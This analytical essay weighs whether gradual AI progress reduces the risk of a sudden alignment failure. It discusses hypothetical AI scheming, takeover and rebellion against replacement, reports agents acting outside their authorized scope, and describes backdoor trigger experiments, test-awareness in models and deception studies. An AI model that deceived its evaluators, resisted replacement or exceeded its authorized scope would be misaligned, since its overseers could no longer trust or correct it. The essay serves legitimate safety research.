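If AI improved steadily along its present curves, without crossing a threshold, until it was far more capable than people, critics of the sharp left turn would be right about capabilities. They would still have to show that alignment improves fast enough to keep up, which capability curves don't measure. Proponents think alignment will fall behind, and they say an AI that could defeat humanity would be just as dangerous if people had predicted when it would arrive.

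### The before/after gap

In a book passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. After it, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so the AI must never make one. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. Speed isn't part of this definition, so an AI that goes from harmless to unstoppable in tiny increments still crosses the gap in one of them.

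Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, illustrates this with a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but eventually it is big enough for a coup to succeed. The general's loyalty before then doesn't show that he will stay loyal, because a coup would have failed.

A simple model of the general's choice shows how smooth growth could lead to an abrupt change in behavior. Let q be the probability that a coup would succeed. Say that success is worth 100 to him, failure is worth nothing, and staying loyal is worth W. He rebels when

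100 × q > W

If W is 60, he stays loyal while his chances climb from 1 to 60 percent, then rebels at 61. This is a threshold effect in his behavior rather than his abilities.

The same formula gives a reason to expect warnings. If the ruler is about to dismiss the general, W might be only 5, and the general would rebel with a 6 percent chance of success and almost certainly fail. An AI might face a similar choice if its developers were about to replace it with a model with different aims. If it expected later models to share its aims, it would have less reason to hurry. In an online discussion of the gap, one of its defenders accepted that a weak AI might gamble like this, but thought that an AI confident of winning would still be in a new situation.

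Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in their supplement by imagining that someone is considering a coworker, Bob, for dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that researchers with a good theory of cognition might read an AI's mind, or make it believe it had a real chance to take over. But they would be relying on a theory nobody had tested in the real situation. If the AI had meanwhile built smarter successors, the theory would also have to work for minds nobody had studied.

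One critic answered that a difference in conditions may not matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. An AI will have an option after the gap that it lacked before, but that doesn't establish how likely alignment methods are to fail as a result.

### Harms's reply and Collier's dilemma

Collier took Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that work on present systems is irrelevant because those systems are too unlike a superintelligence. Harms thinks their real position is that the work is insufficient. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but a miss would kill everyone.

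Harms accepts much of the gradual view, which he likens to a role-playing game in which players fight weak monsters until they are ready for the strongest one. He agrees that a long, slow period with weaker AI would probably teach people useful things, but says they would be learning from failures at related and probably easier goals. The first dangerous AI might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming, though he finds this hard to judge and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

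The asteroid example shows that the number of attempts and the value of practice are separate questions, and it suggests that a single attempt needn't be hopeless. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. That was a good rehearsal because a dangerous asteroid obeys the same physics and wouldn't start behaving differently once it was close enough to hit Earth. To argue that having only one attempt makes failure nearly certain, proponents have to show that practice on weaker AI would be much more misleading than this rehearsal.

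Collier pressed Yudkowsky and Soares on this point in her reply to Harms. Their book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI whose engineers let it think for 16 hours overnight, using a new method for running a lot of reasoning in parallel. Sable works out how to get around its training and escape. Collier argues that if Sable's abilities are new in kind, the story depends on the radical discontinuity that Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't require. If Sable only does more intensely what existing models already do, such as cheating on tests, then what people learned from those models should help contain it. In the book, clever tricks contain the earlier models but fail against a smarter one. Collier calls this a parable and says that whether a safeguard works depends on the details of the safeguard and the AI.

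A defender of the book replied that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts without being able to act on them, and that the technical advances in the story are about the usual size for a new generation of models. The defender thus accepts that Sable is a stronger version of something familiar, but such a system can still be dangerous. A burglar who gets slightly better at picking locks may open a door that he couldn't open last week, using the same methods. Knowing those methods helps a locksmith design a better lock, but it doesn't strengthen the one already on the door. Collier can therefore conclude that old lessons would apply to Sable, but not that old safeguards would hold, so someone would still have to use those lessons to build new safeguards in time.

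She also questions where the gap is, arguing that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on how people respond and what AI they have. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would take many slow experiments. AI might therefore outperform human experts at many things for some time before any system could take over alone.

### The long middle range

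Barnett and colleagues base their argument on that intermediate period. They point out that nobody could easily shut Microsoft off like a tool, but Microsoft could not easily conquer the world either. They make the same point about genetically enhanced humans, who might eventually be able to defeat everyone else but would pass through many stages first. In each case, people could notice and correct problems before the power became overwhelming. Barnett and colleagues say this has already worked with language models, which became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

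Yudkowsky and Soares compared superintelligences to dragons that, once grown, would roast anyone who tried to enslave them, however fast they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody has raised a dragon, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make one safer, but that developers do have experience of making AI safer step by step.

In the discussion of Bob, an alignment researcher argued that there will be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They will do short programming jobs, then an intern's work, then run teams, and perhaps eventually a town or a province. The danger would stay hidden only if every Bob concealed his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher thought very unlikely. He expected to see increasingly large failures, though he accepted that people might explain them all away and so miss every one of their many chances.

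The value of a middle range depends on how long it lasts. If it spans a hundredfold rise in METR's time horizon, AI would take nearly four years to pass through it at METR's original rate of about 3.3-fold a year, or two years at tenfold a year. Microsoft has stayed in the middle range for decades. Courts can fine it, and its employees can refuse to cooperate. The comparison is better evidence that a middle range exists than that people would use it well.

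MacAskill expects each generation of AI to help people align the next. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, which would be fast but leave several chances to check the results. Bensinger expects humans and weak AIs to make almost no progress on the deep problems of alignment. He argues that an AI that can't notice that its own aims differ from its developers' is probably not smart enough to do the research.

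MacAskill responded by asking how anyone could be so confident that all this work would be insufficient, even with extra time and help from AIs close to human level. That's a fair question for someone who claims near-certainty. Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which automated researchers worked on mitigating ten alignment failures, is an early experiment with this kind of help. Such work could save people a lot of labor. But no one can mitigate a failure until somebody notices it, and Bensinger worries about failures that stay hidden until an AI can win.

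### How much difference a gradual path makes

Bensinger compares slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Whether the comparison is right depends on where the risk comes from, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose 20 equal steps lead from present AI to full superintelligence, and AI becomes able to take over after the tenth. At each step, alignment methods have a 2 percent chance of failing, independently of the other steps. People can repair a failure in the first ten steps but not in the last ten. The chance of an irreparable failure is then

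1 − 0.98^10 = 18 percent

If AI covered all 20 steps in one leap, with no opportunity for repairs, the chance of an irreparable failure would be 33 percent. If progress were gradual, people might also learn enough from the early failures to cut the later failure rate to 0.5 percent per step, and the chance of an irreparable failure would then fall to 5 percent.

We can now add a one-off risk of 30 percent at the crossing, because the AI suddenly has a new option even if the last step was small.

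| Failure rate on each later step | No extra risk at the crossing | 30 percent extra risk at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 43 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent |

Learning from weaker systems removes nearly three quarters of the risk when the crossing adds no risk, but less than a quarter when it adds 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side needs to establish. Proponents who call smooth progress irrelevant need to show that the risk at the crossing is very large and that practice can't reduce it. Critics need to show that this risk is small, or that earlier learning reduces it too. The before/after gap explains why there might be such a risk but doesn't establish its size.

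If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap, smooth progress so far can't refute their main conclusion, because that conclusion doesn't depend on speed. But smoothness affects how much time people have and how similar the last safe system is to the first dangerous one. It would be irrelevant only if neither could change the odds much.

### Whether alignment generalizes farther than capabilities

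All of this assumes that alignment lags behind capabilities. Soares expects it to, because practical success pushes a system towards good thinking more strongly than anything pushes its aims towards what its developers intend. Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, so good judgment should carry over to new situations better than skill does. One piece of his evidence is that reward models, which score the answers of other AI models, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score.

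Byrnes points out that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Its judgment would then already cover new powers when it acquired them. If it were unsure what people wanted, it could ask them or act cautiously.

An AI can know what people want without wanting it, just as a con artist may understand his victim's wishes very well. Reward models are easy to train, which suggests that human preferences are fairly easy to learn. But a model can use that knowledge to please people, to manipulate them, or to please them only when somebody is watching.

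*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, gives a detailed argument for the pessimistic side. If a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems usually start with the digit 2, that expectation will eventually cause a calculation to fail. A model designing a bridge will notice that the design doesn't work, trace the error and stop relying on the expectation. It corrects itself without help from its trainers because the error keeps causing failures it can detect.

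Training meant to make the model nice might also give it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices this desire, it might dislike and suppress it, but it could equally decide that it dislikes being nice, or blend the two into something new. It judges its desires by its other desires, and no external failure, like a bridge collapsing, shows it which ones its trainers intended. Similarly, people try to control the adrenaline that evolved to help them escape tigers when it gets in the way during a mathematics test, but they don't give up contraception just because it defeats evolution's "purpose".

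The essay also argues that sloppy training can produce capable systems more easily than aligned ones. A developer who accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data still gets a more knowledgeable model, but a mistake in the data meant to teach values could leave the model with the wrong values. Even without mistakes, a well-meaning AI might not get the highest score, because it wouldn't always tell graders what they wanted to hear.

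These are good reasons to expect capabilities to need less help than alignment, but they don't show that alignment must fail. The essay allows that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, though the trainers would first have to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to outweigh its others. Such a model could check its values with people, as long as they were there to answer.

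### Supervision

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two views by matching each to a different level of human supervision. His fictional designer Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, and they invented things she had never considered when she chose their drives. If she had stayed, she could have told them what she thought of each invention. Similarly, a person working alongside an AI can state new preferences whenever the two discover something new. The optimistic view fits this arrangement, while the pessimistic one fits an AI that generates, selects and accumulates ideas by itself, because it keeps encountering options that nobody considered when training it.

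Byrnes expects people to give up close supervision, because an AI can't run a company unless it can work out new things in new fields without waiting for approval. He is willing to assume that improving AI tools will make future alignment researchers perhaps 50 percent more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain would require AI that can do open-ended research alone, and researchers would need to have aligned that kind of AI already.

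Rising time horizons can also make human checks less frequent. Suppose a person checks an AI's work at the end of each task. Work that would take a person 12 hours gets 180 checks if it consists of four-minute tasks, but only one if it is a single task. Developers can add checks during longer tasks, but then the AI saves less human labor. So even if capabilities grow perfectly smoothly, AI can gradually move out of the conditions in which alignment generalizes well.

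A reader of Byrnes's essay thought gradual scaling would still help. If each model were only 10 percent more capable than the last, methods that worked on one would probably work on the next, and developers could add whatever was missing from the training data. The reader also noted that language models learn from millions of detailed accounts of how people feel and judge, while Ev's humans got only a few crude drives. Byrnes answered that the change he is worried about hasn't begun, so nobody can settle the question by looking at current models. He thinks an AI's good motives could survive long periods of independent thought, but he doesn't expect that to happen by default.

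He adds that even an obedient AI might not be enough. Governments fund dangerous research on viruses because they want to, so an obedient assistant wouldn't stop them. An AI that talked them out of it would be using its own judgment instead of following their preferences, and that judgment would have to be good.

### How training spreads beyond its subject

Experiments since 2025 show that training a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior across many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

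In one version of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, and the model apparently learned something from the context about what kind of assistant it was. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

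A small amount of training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject it was trained on without showing up on a capability curve, which is important for the dispute over smooth progress. But repairs can also be small, since OpenAI researchers later found that fine-tuning a misaligned model of this kind on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

Good behavior can generalize too. In another OpenAI study, training beneficial behavior in one domain improved alignment in unrelated ones and made models harder to steer towards bad behavior. This is some of the best evidence for Millidge's side, because it concerns what models do and not just what they know. Together, the results suggest that models learn broad traits, good or bad, from narrow examples, but not that the good traits will automatically prevail.

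*Selective Generalization* reports a consistent tradeoff between improving capabilities and keeping alignment during further training, and finds that mixing alignment examples into the data is not enough to remove it. It also notes that Anthropic saw worse alignment after training Claude 4 on data about AI safety. Capability training can therefore reduce a model's existing alignment, and developers have to keep working to preserve it.

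Misalignment may also pass from one model to another. Developers often train cheaper models on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. According to Qureshi's account of an interview with Evans, removing the visibly bad outputs may not be enough to prevent this. Unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggered them, or appear in one of the cheaper models but not another. If so, a new model's resemblance to its predecessor is not entirely reassuring, because it could have inherited faults that nobody had found.

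Evidence from the most capable systems is less controlled. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorized. Earlier that year, AI agents had also taken unauthorized actions outside their tests.

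Both sides can cite the shelved release as evidence. Barnett and colleagues' process worked in that the developer found a fault and held the model back. But staying within an authorized scope is among the most basic things people ask of an agent, and greater capability alone had not made models reliable at it.

### Looking for an alignment curve

Nobody has a chart of alignment that can be compared with METR's chart of capabilities to check whether alignment keeps pace. METR measures capabilities by the time tasks take humans, but flattery, cheating on tests and resistance to shutdown have no such common unit. An average over all three could also improve while the most dangerous one got worse.

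A rate of bad behavior also mixes what a model is inclined to do with what it is able to do:

rate of harm = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Suppose one model attempts a forbidden action in 20 percent of runs and succeeds in 10 percent of those attempts. Its successor tries half as often but succeeds 60 percent of the time. The rate of completed harm rises from 2 to 6 percent of runs, even though the newer model is better behaved. Tracking only attempts or only completed harm would miss one of these changes, and both matter.

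Anthropic publishes alignment findings in the system cards that describe how it tested its models, including those for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. To measure a trend across such cards, a developer would have to use the same scenarios, graders and amount of probing for each model, and keep the scenarios out of the training data. That is hard to combine with good safety work, because a developer who finds a failure wants to train it away and then look for new ones.

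In one online discussion, a participant suggested checking whether alignment training still works when models gain an ability, such as accurate translation between English and French. If it still works in the new language, it has survived an advance in capabilities. The participant thought that new abilities had not conflicted with alignment methods so far. Bensinger, however, complains of safeguards that broke as soon as users switched to Portuguese. Researchers could test this systematically by measuring how much of a model's good conduct carries over each time it gains a skill. If good conduct carried over consistently through many advances, that would be much better evidence for the critics than any capability curve.

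One proponent in the discussion of Bob said he would also be impressed if models failed almost none of the safety tests within their abilities, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, works. He said either result would shift his expectations but probably not his overall view. Another participant worried that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero may count every reduction as progress, including reductions that come from a model getting better at hiding.

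### Good behavior as evidence

A model that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If it behaves well in n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.03 percent, or 300 failures in a million uses. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests, which can't include a real chance to take over the world.

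Barnett and colleagues charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, and they also object that this kind of suspicion could be used against anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that developers trained the AI until it acted friendly, so its friendliness is little evidence of its aims. People also know much more about each other's motives than about an AI's, because they have the same kind of mind.

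How much an AI's good behavior should reassure us depends on how often a misaligned AI would slip. If a model that secretly wanted power would give itself away in 1 percent of tests, its chance of passing 1,000 in a row would be about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of good aims. If it slipped only once in 10,000 tests, it would pass all 1,000 about 90 percent of the time, and the same record would be very weak evidence. Gradual progress helps critics of the sharp left turn here, because if AI systems become good at deception gradually, they should go through a period of attempting it badly. But developers who train away each slip they catch may also be training the next model to make fewer visible ones.

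Tests can overstate how well a model is aligned if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of test runs for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models don't think they are being tested.

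A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* raised a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had apparently focused its alignment training on the situations that mattered most, and the model became more aware of being evaluated. Training on the important cases may therefore make developers' best tests less reliable, but if they hold those cases out, they have to hope that good behavior elsewhere will generalize to them.

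Looking inside models could help by providing evidence beyond their behavior. The research that Qureshi describes has found internal representations of traits such as flattery and malice, which researchers can monitor and turn up or down. These representations don't reveal everything a model means by an idea like "evil". Researchers can test such methods on models in which they have planted aims, like the one that began behaving badly when given a secret phrase. If the methods reliably find planted aims across several generations of increasingly capable models, good behavior will be easier to trust, though an aim that a model developed by itself might look different inside.
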